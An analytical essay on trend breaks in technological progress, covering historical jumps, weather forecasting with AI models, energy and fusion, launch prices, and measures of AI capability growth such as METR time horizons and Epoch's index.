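The researchers measured each jump by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to reach the new level. Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, work only when very cold. For decades, the highest temperature at which any known material could superconduct rose by 0.41 degrees a year. A new class of ceramics reached about 30 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) in 1986, and one of them passed 90 in 1987. At the old pace, that 60-degree rise would have taken about 140 years (AI Impacts,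 2015).

This unit makes jumps in slow fields look larger. An overnight doubling counts as 70 years of progress in a field that grows at 1% a year, but only a year and a half in one that grows at 60%, the rate Felten gives for computing. At 60% a year, a century of progress is a factor of more than 100 billion billion, so a field growing that fast could hardly ever produce a hundred-year jump, however disruptive its advances were. AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years in the ratings of chess programs, or in image recognition when the neural network AlexNet won a well-known contest in 2012. Both results are evidence against a large jump, but not against a shift that would transform a slower field.

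The ten large jumps had varied causes. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had improved from half to twice the strength of TNT by weight. In 1945 nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times the strength of TNT, a jump that AI Impacts equates to around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. They drew on newly discovered physics and required a project costing about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. They also depend on a threshold, since a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material. Yet AI Impacts found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar, so the size of the jump depends on what is measured.

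A sudden jump in one measure can come from steady growth in another. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best passenger liners, a jump equal to roughly 350 years of progress. Aeroplanes had been steadily getting faster and flying further for 16 years, but their speed could not affect the Atlantic record until one had the range to cross. Those years of progress then appeared in the record all at once. The same thing happened with intercontinental missiles in 1957. Grace points out that anyone following the faster-improving technology could have predicted such a jump.

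### Ships and the choice of baseline

The number of years of progress a jump represents also depends on which curve the researchers extend. With the rounded figures above, the jump to nuclear weapons equals about 5,600 years of progress if they extend an exponential trend for explosives, and three million years if they extend a straight line.

The clearest example is the *Great Eastern*, Isambard Kingdom Brunel's 1850s steamship, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no long record of ships in general, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's largest warships. If their size had followed a linear or exponential trend, the *Great Eastern* would have been about 400 years ahead of its time. But their growth was closer to a hyperbola that would reach infinite size in the late 1860s. On that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years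 early, and the smaller jumps in the warship records disappear.

The *Great Eastern*'s jump in size looks smaller against a hyperbolic trend, partly because of how hyperbolas work. A hyperbola twelve years from its mathematical singularity will pass through every larger size within those twelve years, so a ship built at that point can't be more than twelve years ahead of the trend. The hyperbola also predicted later ships poorly. The *Great Eastern* lost money as a passenger ship, and by many measures nobody built a larger one for about forty years. The judgment that its size was nearly on trend therefore depends on a curve that soon stopped fitting.

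### How common jumps and trend breaks are

About a third of the trends contained at least one large, clear jump, and such jumps supplied around 14% of all the progress. AI Impacts calls its results a loose upper bound for similar trends, because it had looked for jumps where it expected them. Jumps were most common in measures of single product features, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun. Including smaller and less certain jumps, these measures averaged 4.6 per trend, compared with 0.7 for all others. A designer can push one feature very far by sacrificing the rest, as German engineers did with the Paris Gun of the First World War. It fired shells 25 miles into the air, against about one mile for earlier guns, but its payload was small and its barrel wore out quickly. Measures closer to overall performance usually improved more smoothly.

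Trend breaks were common too. Grace counted 15 trends in which the pace changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. Several of the changes were very large:

| Record | Earlier pace | Later pace | What arrived at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting temperature | 0.41 degrees a year | 5.7 degrees a year | New ceramics |
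| Land speed | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | Jet-propelled vehicles |
| Airspeed | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | The Fairey Delta 2 aircraft |
| Books produced | Doubled in 104 years | Doubled in 43 years | The printing press |
| Brightest artificial light | 0.5% a year | 90% a year | Argon flashes, then lasers |

These breaks are evidence against the idea that every field keeps one rate of progress for ever. Farmer and Lafond found steadier progress, but they measured costs, which combine many small improvements in materials, design and production. The breaks in the table come mostly from extreme records, which a single new device or material can set. Some breaks faded within decades, as in airspeed, where records stopped rising.

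### Whether machines designing machines caused any of them

All the breaks in the table can be explained without a design loop. Most came from new physical effects, new materials and new engines, and the printing press spread knowledge without designing anything. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) looks at technologies that did help to produce more of themselves. Steam engines made it cheaper to mine the coal that fuelled them, yet British output per person never grew by more than 1% a year in the 1700s. Electricity made it cheaper to manufacture generating equipment, but prices and quantities changed gradually over decades. Moore's law shows no break at the introduction of Verilog, a language for describing a chip's circuits so that software can process the design.

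The Verilog case comes closest to machines designing machines, and it is evidence against a strong effect from partial automation. But engineers still did much of the work, so it doesn't show what full automation would do. The same limitation applies to every dataset here. The patents Singh and colleagues studied end in 2015, and Farmer and Lafond published that year, long before AI did a substantial share of research.

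*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines self-sustaining acceleration as a growth rate that is higher when the level of technology is higher, with outside inputs held fixed. In its basic model, this is the same as an *r* above 1. The condition about inputs is hard to check. When a field speeds up while its spending and chip supply are also growing faster, those extra inputs may explain the whole speedup. Convincing evidence would be a growth rate that keeps rising after researchers subtract the effect of those inputs. The evidence would be stronger if the rise began when machines took over the design work, and if similar fields that still relied on people did not speed up.

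Counts of activity cannot replace such measurements. *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (2026) finds that trends in AI patenting broke in 2010 or 2011 across most areas of technology. This shows that more people were patenting AI, but not that the patented products improved faster. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (2024) finds breaks in the growth of knowledge at scattered dates in many disciplines, such as 1948, 1965, 1980 and 1999 in algebra and 1956 and 2006 in agronomy. Because there are so many breaks, one that follows the arrival of a new design tool is weak evidence that the tool caused it.

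Farmer and Lafond's formulas give a rough idea of how long it might take to detect faster growth. Suppose a forecaster has 16 yearly changes to work from and the growth rate then doubles. The cost of memory chips, which has fluctuated a great deal, would take about seven years to move two standard errors away from the forecast, a common threshold for ruling out chance. The cost of transistors, which has changed at a similar rate but more steadily, would take only a year or two. A tenfold rise in the growth rate would stand out within a year in either field, though one year's data could not rule out a one-time jump.

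## Weather forecasting, energy and space as test cases

If all technology followed one smooth exponential curve, that curve should appear in weather forecasting, energy and space travel, which all have records going back half a century or more. But the shape of each field's record depends on which measure people choose.

### A day per decade

Weather forecasters usually measure progress by how many days ahead they can forecast well. A standard test uses the height at which air pressure drops to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual departures from the usual height. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) treats a score above 60% as useful and one above 80% as highly accurate. It reports that forecasts for three to ten days ahead had been gaining about one day per decade,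 so a six-day forecast in 2015 was about as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005.

This growth is linear, so the percentage growth rate falls. Going from five days to six in a decade is growth of 1.8% a year, while going from ten to eleven in a decade is less than 1% a year.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation with a leading global forecasting system, counts how often its temperature forecasts are badly wrong. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of large errors fell from about 7% to 3% in 20 years. An exponential decline would halve the share about every 16 years, while a linear one would eliminate large errors in another 15 years, which nobody expects. The record covers little more than one halving, which is too short to show which curve the decline follows.

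The steady gain also includes at least one abrupt change. The southern hemisphere has few weather stations, and its forecasts long lagged behind those for the north. Satellites had been observing the south for years, but forecasters could not make full use of the data until they adopted a method that adjusts the starting state of a forecast to best fit all the observations made over several hours. ECMWF introduced this method in 1997, after more than ten years of development. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet's chart shows forecast accuracy in the two hemispheres converging after 1999, with the south having caught up quickly while the north kept improving at roughly its old pace.

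Some years are also easier to forecast than others. To allow for this, ECMWF compares its forecasts with those of an older system that it keeps unchanged. Its average error in predicting the position of tropical cyclones three days ahead recently fell to a record low of just under 150 km. But Haiden and colleagues found that the error had stayed roughly constant relative to the older system's for several years, so part of the record was due to an easy season.

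### What more computing bought

Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet estimate that the computing power used for forecasting has grown tenfold every five years since the 1980s. Useful forecasts have lengthened by about one day per decade over that period, so each extra day came with about a hundred times more computing power.

Conventional forecasting divides the atmosphere into boxes and solves the equations of physics for each one. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) note in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* that doubling the resolution takes eight times the computing. ECMWF reduced the width of its boxes from 210 km in 1979 to 9 km in 2016. By that rule, the smaller boxes take about 13,000 times as much computing. Forecasters also run an ensemble, a set of forecasts with slightly different starting states, to see how uncertain the outcome is. This can multiply the computing required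 by another 50 to 100.

Thompson and his co-authors compared computing with results at the US weather agency, NOAA. Its average error in predicting temperatures three days ahead fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017, while its computing power grew by about 48% a year. Each tenfold increase in computing went with a fall of a third of a degree. They found similar patterns in four other fields:

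| Task | Change that went with ten times the computing | Share of variation that computing explains |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature three days ahead | Error down by 0.33°F | 94% |
| Chess programs | Up 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go programs | Up 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Predicting the shapes of proteins | Up 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| BP's offshore exploratory drilling | Success rate up 43 percentage points | 85% |

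Researchers concluded that linear improvement requires exponential growth in computing. According to Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad uses this result as evidence that machine intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware it runs on.

The finding is weaker than it looks because the temperature error only halved, and over so small a range a straight line and an exponential are nearly the same. If each tenfold increase in computing cut the error by 8% instead of by a third of a degree, the error would still fall from 5.8 degrees to about 3.0 over the period. Halfway through, the two rules differ by less than a quarter of a degree, hardly more than the scatter in the data. The linear rule also has to fail eventually, because nine more tenfold increases would bring the error to zero.

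The choice of units also affects how progress looks in the other fields. A gain of 242 Elo points multiplies a program's odds of winning by about four, so the game results look exponential when measured in odds. Protein scores and drilling success can't exceed 100%, so they could never show explosive growth. The protein result is also based on only five systems.

A correlation also cannot show how much of the improvement computing caused. Satellites and forecasting methods improved over the same years, and Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet say the contributions are hard to separate because each depends on the others. Thompson and colleagues reply that weather agencies test whether extra computing improves forecasts before they pay for it. Such tests show that computing helps, but not that it accounts for the full third of a degree.

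The linear rule describes what computing adds to a weather forecast. Even if it is right, it has limited bearing on a design loop, in which better computers help design better computers, because a better forecast doesn't help anyone design a computer. But forecasters needed a hundredfold increase in computing for each extra day of forecast, which shows that fast growth in an input can produce slow growth in the result people care about.

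### Forecasting without the equations

The data on temperature forecasts end in 2017. In 2023 two companies published neural networks that forecast the weather without solving the equations of physics: Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, describe the basic step as

x(t + Δt) = N(x(t))

Here x(t) is the state of the global atmosphere at time *t*, N is the network, and Δt is usually between 6 and 24 hours. The network predicts the next state, then repeats the step from its own prediction until it reaches the target day. Developers train it on about 40 years of past weather, reconstructed from observations using a physics model. Many experts had doubted that forecasting from data alone could work, since by one estimate it would need about 10³⁰ years of records.

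ECMWF began running its own AI system operationally in February 2025 and added an ensemble version in July. Haiden, Janousek and their co-authors report that the best AI models lead ECMWF's physics model by about a third of a forecast day. At the old pace of a day per decade, that is about three years of progress. The lead is larger on some measures. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports errors 5% to 15% lower for most variables and a gain of up to a day for rain and snow. The AI system predicts the tracks of tropical cyclones better than the physics model but tends to underestimate their strength.

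NOAA's results are less consistent. In a seminar abstract, NOAA (2025) called its AI ensemble comparable to its physics ensemble, but *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* reports that the AI ensemble adds a day of skill, or about ten years of progress at the old pace. Both report that a hybrid of 31 AI forecasts and 31 physics forecasts beats either ensemble alone, so the physics model evidently still contributes something that the AI model lacks.

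The reduction in computing is much larger. CBS News reported that NOAA's main AI model uses 0.3% of the computing of its physics counterpart for a 16-day forecast. This reduction of more than 300-fold equals about 15 years of growth in NOAA's computing power at its earlier rate. The ensembles offer a fairer comparison because NOAA matched their resolution. The AI ensemble needs about 9% of the computing of the physics ensemble, an elevenfold reduction. These figures exclude the computing used for training, which developers do once for each version of a model.

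For decades, better weather forecasts required much more computing. AI models then made forecasts at least as good with a small fraction of the computing. A 2017 projection of NOAA's computing needs based on the old relationship would have missed this change, however well it fitted past data.

Forecast accuracy has jumped, but so far there is no clear evidence that it now improves faster than before. ECMWF's physics forecasts made their largest gain in more than a decade just before its AI system went into service. That gain came from conventional upgrades introduced in late 2024, such as better use of temperature readings from weather stations, so AI does not account for all of the improvement in 2025. Haiden and colleagues also found that the physics model tends to catch up with the AI models unless developers retrain the AI models on recent data.

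Developers are adding abilities quickly. ECMWF (2026) reports that the second version of its AI system went into operation on May 12, 2026, and that it also forecasts ocean waves, more accurately than the physics model when predicting several days ahead. The AI systems still depend on physics models for their training data and usually for their starting state. In November, *From observations to forecasts* (ECMWF, 2026) described an experimental system that works directly from observations, without needing a physics model to prepare its starting state. These networks predict the weather and don't design their successors, so none of this is a design loop.

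### The limit that chaos sets

Forecasting has an unusually well-studied ceiling. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in a forecast's starting state grow until the forecast is useless. Suppose that errors double every T days. A starting error e₀ then reaches the largest tolerable error, E, after

t = T log₂(E/e₀)

days. Halving the starting error always adds T days. Exponentially better measurements therefore extend forecasts by a constant amount per decade, which may help to explain why the record is linear.

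In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that better instruments could not extend forecasts indefinitely, because errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones and then spread to larger scales. Each halving of the starting error would then add less forecast time than the one before. If the first halving adds two days, the second adds one, the third adds half a day and so on, even perfect measurements would add only four days. This limit is the strict meaning of the "butterfly effect". The arithmetic is the same as in Yudkowsky's shrinking doublings, where endless progress fits into a finite time, but here endless improvement in measurement extends the forecast by only a finite time.

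Estimates of how far ahead weather can be forecast have risen slightly. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week limit to a 1966 study in which errors doubled every five days. A 2019 study found that cutting today's starting errors tenfold would extend forecast skill outside the tropics to about 15 days. Simulations with more detailed storm clouds give limits of about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them. The best models now score above 60% for about nine days, so the old pace of about one day gained per decade could continue for roughly another six decades before reaching a 15-day limit.

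Vonich and Hakim tested the limit by looking for better starting states. They ran GraphCast from each of 732 starting times in 2020 and compared the forecasts with the weather that followed. They then repeatedly calculated which small changes to the starting state would reduce the error, and made those changes. The adjusted forecasts had 86% less error after ten days. In a smaller set of cases, which they adjusted using up to 32 days of later weather, the score stayed above 60% for 27.5 days.

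The method requires knowing the outcome in advance, so this was not forecasting. It shows that GraphCast can stay close to the real weather for weeks from some starting states, but not that anyone could identify those states in time. Some of the adjustments also compensated for GraphCast's flaws. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21%, on day four.

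Another problem with using AI models to test this limit is that they can miss the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh, Li and their co-authors made tiny changes to starting states and measured how fast the resulting forecasts drifted apart. In physics models, the smallest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, whereas in the AI models, differences of every size grew at the same slower rate. GraphCast probably shares this weakness, since the version used in the 2020 experiment has a coarse grid that leaves out small weather systems. Its success over 30 days is therefore weak evidence about the real atmosphere, where small errors do grow quickly.

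Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the missing effect to training data that leave out small, fast processes. They tested this on a simplified mathematical system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables at widely spaced times predicted them about seven times more accurately than networks trained on everything. The same trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather. The version that advances 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the one-hour version did so for only 2.0 days. Small errors grew quickly in the one-hour version, as they do in physics models. Part of the drop in forecast length may simply come from taking 24 times as many steps, each of which can add error.

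Newer designs still have this weakness. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent AI models that produce a range of possible forecasts, and all four had difficulty reproducing the fast early growth of very small errors.

Longer-range forecasts predict less detail. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), published on December 4, describes an experimental AI system that forecasts six weeks ahead and matches the physics ensemble from the second week onward. After about two weeks, most information about the starting state is lost, and what can still be predicted comes from slow patterns, such as a large area of tropical storms that moves eastward around the globe. The system follows the storms in this pattern about eight days further ahead than the physics model. A typical result is that Christmas week 2026 will probably be about 1°C warmer than usual across most of Europe.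 An energy company can use that forecast, but it does not predict the weather on Christmas Day.

### Solar modules, coal and energy use

Energy includes the best example of exponential progress in these three fields and some of the clearest exceptions. Farmer and Lafond compare three ways of producing electricity. Solar modules cost $256 per watt of capacity in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) and $0.82 in 2013. The price had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. After adjusting for inflation, coal cost about the same as in 1890, and its price had fluctuated by a factor of about three with no lasting trend. The cost of American nuclear power had risen two- or threefold since the first commercial plants, although experts kept forecasting much lower costs.

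Even solar prices haven't fallen at a constant percentage rate. They must have fallen by about 16% a year before 1980 to get from $1,910 to the price that the later trend implies for that year. They stalled in the mid-2000s, when refined silicon ran short, and later fell faster than before. A decline of 10% a year from the 2013 price would have brought modules to about 26 cents by 2024, but they were selling for around 10 cents. A forecaster who assumed that rate in 2013 would have correctly predicted a fall but overestimated the 2024 price by a factor of more than two. That error is within the usual range for such forecasts, so it is only weak evidence of a trend break.

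Lithium-ion batteries have followed a similar path over a shorter period. A battery pack cost well over $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and about $115 in 2024. The price fell by roughly 17% a year on average, despite a small rise in 2022. Factories make both products in huge numbers of identical units, so manufacturers can keep refining the process. Nuclear plants are large construction projects, and builders get far fewer chances to learn from one to the next.

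Solar electricity gets cheaper more slowly than solar modules do, because owners also pay for land, frames, wiring and labour. Farmer and Lafond note that these other costs have fallen more slowly. If modules make up 15% of the cost of a solar farm, halving their price again saves only 7.5% of the total. Physics also limits the modules' efficiency. An ordinary silicon cell can turn at most about a third of sunlight into electricity, and good commercial modules already convert more than a fifth.

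Growth in energy use per person, by contrast, has slowed sharply. World energy use per person grew by more than 3% a year in the late 1960s, but it has grown by only about a quarter in total since 1973, or less than half a percent a year. In the United States it has fallen by about a fifth from its peak in the 1970s. The trend changed because oil became expensive and engineers found ways to do the same work with less energy, not because of a physical limit. Since lower energy use can be a sign of better technology, energy use by itself is a poor measure of progress.

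### Fusion's long pause

Fusion power would release energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does. Researchers often measure progress by multiplying the fuel's density, its temperature and how long it holds its heat. In the best magnetic machines, this product doubled about every two years from around 1970 until the late 1990s, about as fast as the number of transistors on a chip. In 1997 the Joint European Torus in England produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating, a ratio of 0.67. No magnetic machine beat that ratio for at least 25 years.

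Progress stalled at a gain of 0.67 because larger magnetic machines took decades to fund and build, which made each step slower and more expensive. No physical limit prevented a higher gain. Progress resumed with a different method in December 2022, when the National Ignition Facility in California used lasers to compress a small fuel capsule. The capsule released 3.15 megajoules from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, a gain of about 1.5. By 2025 the facility had increased the gain to more than 4.

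The choice of measure again makes a large difference. The lasers draw about 300 megajoules from the electricity grid for each shot, so the best shots released only about 3% of the energy the facility consumed. Customers care about how much electricity fusion plants supply to the grid, and that figure has always been zero. If a plant ever supplies power, decades of progress will show up in that figure all at once, as happened with the first Atlantic flight.

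### Launch prices and the farthest journey

The usual measure of progress in space is the price of putting a kilogram into low Earth orbit. From 1970 to 2000 it averaged roughly $18,500, with no clear downward trend. The Space Shuttle was supposed to lower it by being reusable, but each flight cost about $1.5 billion and could carry 27,500 kg, which works out to about $54,500 per kilogram. Crews had to do so much work on the Shuttle between flights that reusing it saved little.

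The price then fell sharply with SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. The fall began before SpaceX first reused a booster, the large lower part of the rocket, in 2017. In 2013 the company advertised a launch for $56.5 million with a capacity of 13,150 kg, or about $4,300 per kilogram. By 2018 a launch cost $62 million and the maximum capacity was 22,800 kg, or about $2,700 per kilogram. Much of the improvement since 2013 came from more powerful engines. However, the rocket can lift the full 22,800 kg only if SpaceX throws the booster away. With a reusable booster, the price is closer to $4,000 per kilogram.

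The list price has since risen, reaching about $70 million by the mid-2020s. SpaceX's own costs have probably fallen, but with few cheap competitors it has had little reason to pass on the savings. Prices were flat for three decades, then fell steeply, and have been roughly flat since.

Someone who looked only at the average for 1970 to 2000 and the price in 2018 could easily miss this. An exponential curve can be drawn through any two prices, and one from $18,500 in 2000 to $2,700 in 2018 falls by about 10% a year, much the same as the long-run rate for solar modules. But solar prices fell through many separate improvements over several decades, while launch prices fell mainly because one company entered the market.

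Launch prices could fall much further. A kilogram in low orbit has about 34 megajoules more energy than it had on the ground, which would cost about a dollar as household electricity. Rockets waste most of their energy and need a lot of fuel, but fuel is still a tiny part of the price. Launches remain expensive because of the cost of building, checking and flying the vehicles. Larger, fully reusable rockets might lower prices again if they avoid the long repairs the Shuttle needed between flights.

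Worldwide attempts to reach orbit fell from about 140 in 1967 to about 55 in 2005, then rose to more than 250 in 2024. Many of the recent flights carried SpaceX's own communications satellites, so the company created much of the demand for its rockets.

The farthest distance people have travelled from Earth has barely increased since 1970. Yuri Gagarin reached an altitude of 327 km in 1961, and the crew of Apollo 13 reached about 400,000 km nine years later, an increase of more than a thousandfold. If that exponential growth had continued, people would have reached the nearest star in about 1993, which would have required travelling faster than light. The Apollo 13 record stood for more than half a century, and any flight round the Moon can beat it by only a few percent. The United States had reached its political goal and stopped paying for longer journeys.

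The distance travelled by robotic spacecraft is one of the few records that grow almost exactly linearly. Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, moves away from the Sun at about 17 km a second, or more than 500 million km a year. This increases its distance by only about 2% a year, and the percentage keeps falling as the distance grows.

### One field that AI has changed

The three fields do not share a smooth exponential curve, and the measures within each field don't share one either:

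| Record | Shape | Main break | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful range of weather forecasts | Linear, about a day per decade | Small jump with AI models | Probably two to three weeks for daily weather |
| Computing for each forecast | Exponential rise | Sharp drop with AI models | None known |
| Price of solar modules | Roughly exponential fall | Pace varied; no lasting break clear | Cost of materials |
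| Price of coal | Flat for over a century | None | Does not apply |
| World energy use per person | Fast growth, then slow | 1970s | None close |
| Performance of magnetic fusion | Exponential, then stalled | Late 1990s | None at the level reached |
| Launch price | Flat, steep fall, roughly flat | Falcon 9 in the 2010s | Far below today's price |
| Farthest human journey | Steep rise, then almost flat | 1970 | Speed of light |

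Someone could still combine these records into a single index that grows smoothly, but the smoothness would come from the choice of measures and weights. Only solar modules and batteries have followed a roughly exponential trend for long, modules for decades and batteries for more than a decade. Most of the others changed course because of money, demand or a new method, and a curve fitted beforehand would not have predicted the change.

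Of the three fields, AI has clearly changed the trend only in weather forecasting. The largest breaks from trend in energy and launch prices came before AI did much engineering work, and their causes are well known. In forecasting, AI greatly reduced the computing needed for each forecast but improved accuracy less, because more efficient computing does not remove errors in the starting state. Gains may be limited in the same way in other fields if AI speeds up one part of the work and the rest stays slow, as when a fusion team has a perfect design but still has to build the machine.

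## Whether AI progress has sped up since AI began to help build it

If using AI to design technology can push progress above its past trend in any field, the change should appear first in AI itself. Developers can use a new AI model to help build its successor almost at once, whereas a better weather model can't do design work. Chan and colleagues add that AI research is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success, and takes place in companies with detailed data on how they work.

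They also report that AI wrote only a few percent of the code that Anthropic approved in January 2025, but more than 80% by May 2026. An acceleration caused by AI's contribution should therefore appear in 2025 or later, and one that began earlier probably has another cause.

### The length of task a model can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which amounts to

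odds of success = (h/t)^β

where t is the time a person needs, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not the time the model spends working on them, which is usually several times less. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model is equally good at all two-hour tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

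In January 2026 METR enlarged its test from 170 to 228 tasks. The table combines the new estimates from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) with one for Claude Opus 4.6 that Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported soon afterwards:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
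| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The horizon doubled every 196 days on average from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. These rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17 a year. The growth looks super-exponential partly because of the choice of tasks. On the old tasks, the doubling times from 2023 and 2024 were 165 and 109 days. The new tasks lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which steepened the trend.

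The test is also running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. The lower end of the range for Opus 4.6 equals the central estimate for Opus 4.5, so the apparent doubling in two and a half months could be mostly noise. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, but she thought it made her January forecast of 24 hours by the end of 2026 look much too low. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

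METR published a new set of measurements in November, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such measurements are getting harder to make. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The steady growth in time horizon therefore applies to work that a computer can check, which is only part of AI research.

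### Epoch's index and the break of 2024

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 on it and GPT-5 scores 150. Combining tests extends the range of ability the index can measure, because models that have mastered the easy benchmarks can still be compared on the hard ones.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, to four measures: this index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics tests and an index of results on WeirdML, a coding benchmark. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked the curve's predictions against the following six months, then repeated this with more data. On every measure except WeirdML, progress had sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023.

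Two straight lines fit those three best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. The line for reasoning models begins with a jump and is two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so we can't tell from the data whether growth is hyperbolic.

WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to reliably show a break in the trend. The three measures on which progress did speed up rely heavily on tasks in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can automatically reward correct ones.

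OpenAI released the first of these models, o1-preview, in September 2024, when AI still wrote very little of the laboratories' code. So people caused this trend break, much as they caused the one in computing around the Second World War. In a comment on the AI Alignment Forum, Popst argued that the index sped up at least 18 months before AI coding tools helped researchers. Popst suspects that the acceleration is temporary, because companies have been expanding expensive new methods from a very low starting point. Only a second acceleration, after 2024, would be evidence for a design loop.

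### Elo points, odds and infinite reliability

Steady progress would appear as a straight line on Epoch's index but as exponential growth in METR's horizon, which is measured in hours. In the mathematics index that Epoch built for its study, each extra point of ability multiplies a model's odds of answering a given question correctly by a constant factor, so a straight line on the index means that the odds grow exponentially. On METR's curve, the odds of success rise with a power of the horizon, so they also grow exponentially when the horizon does.

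The same question arose with chess, where progress was linear in Elo points but exponential in the odds of winning. Ord thinks it is unclear which description is better, and warns that measures of AI as a whole have this problem too. Progress could even show increasing returns on one natural scale and diminishing returns on another.

Ord shows that taking logarithms can remove super-exponential growth but not a mathematical singularity. For example, e^(e^t) grows faster than any exponential, but its natural logarithm is e^t, an ordinary exponential. The hyperbola 1/(1 − 0.1t) becomes infinite in year 10. Its natural logarithm is only 2.3 in year 9, 4.6 in year 9.9 and 6.9 in year 9.99, but it still becomes infinite in year 10, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit.

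Epoch's result is therefore stronger than a bend in METR's horizon would be on a linear scale. Epoch's index already uses something like a logarithmic scale and still curves upward, so the odds must have grown faster than exponentially over that period.

A singularity can disappear when the second measure has a maximum. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, a common measure of reliability in engineering. Suppose a machine fails 100 times in 1,000 hours, and engineers remove 10 of those failures every year. The number of failures falls in a straight line and reaches zero in year 10. The average time between them is 10/(1 − 0.1t) hours, which is ten times the hyperbola above and becomes infinite in the same year, although the machine has only reached 100% reliability. Similarly, physicists found that an infinity at the event horizon in the equations for a black hole came from the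 choice of coordinates.

METR's horizon resembles this measure. If a model had a constant chance of failing in each hour of work, a 5.3-hour horizon would mean a 12% chance per hour, and a 12-hour horizon just under 6%. The horizon would be infinite only if that chance fell to zero on the kinds of task in the test. Even then, the model might lack creativity or the ability to learn quickly from a few examples, and another model might solve harder problems with less computing. The same caution applies to the efficiency of AI software. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing would let today's methods master fields where nobody can score results cleanly.

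### An S-curve with its midpoint in June 2025

The choice of scale also helps to explain the best-known argument that METR's trend is flattening. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. By their calculation, the curve passed its midpoint on June 6, 2025, so growth in hours had already begun to slow while METR was still projecting an exponential. A version of the paper, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

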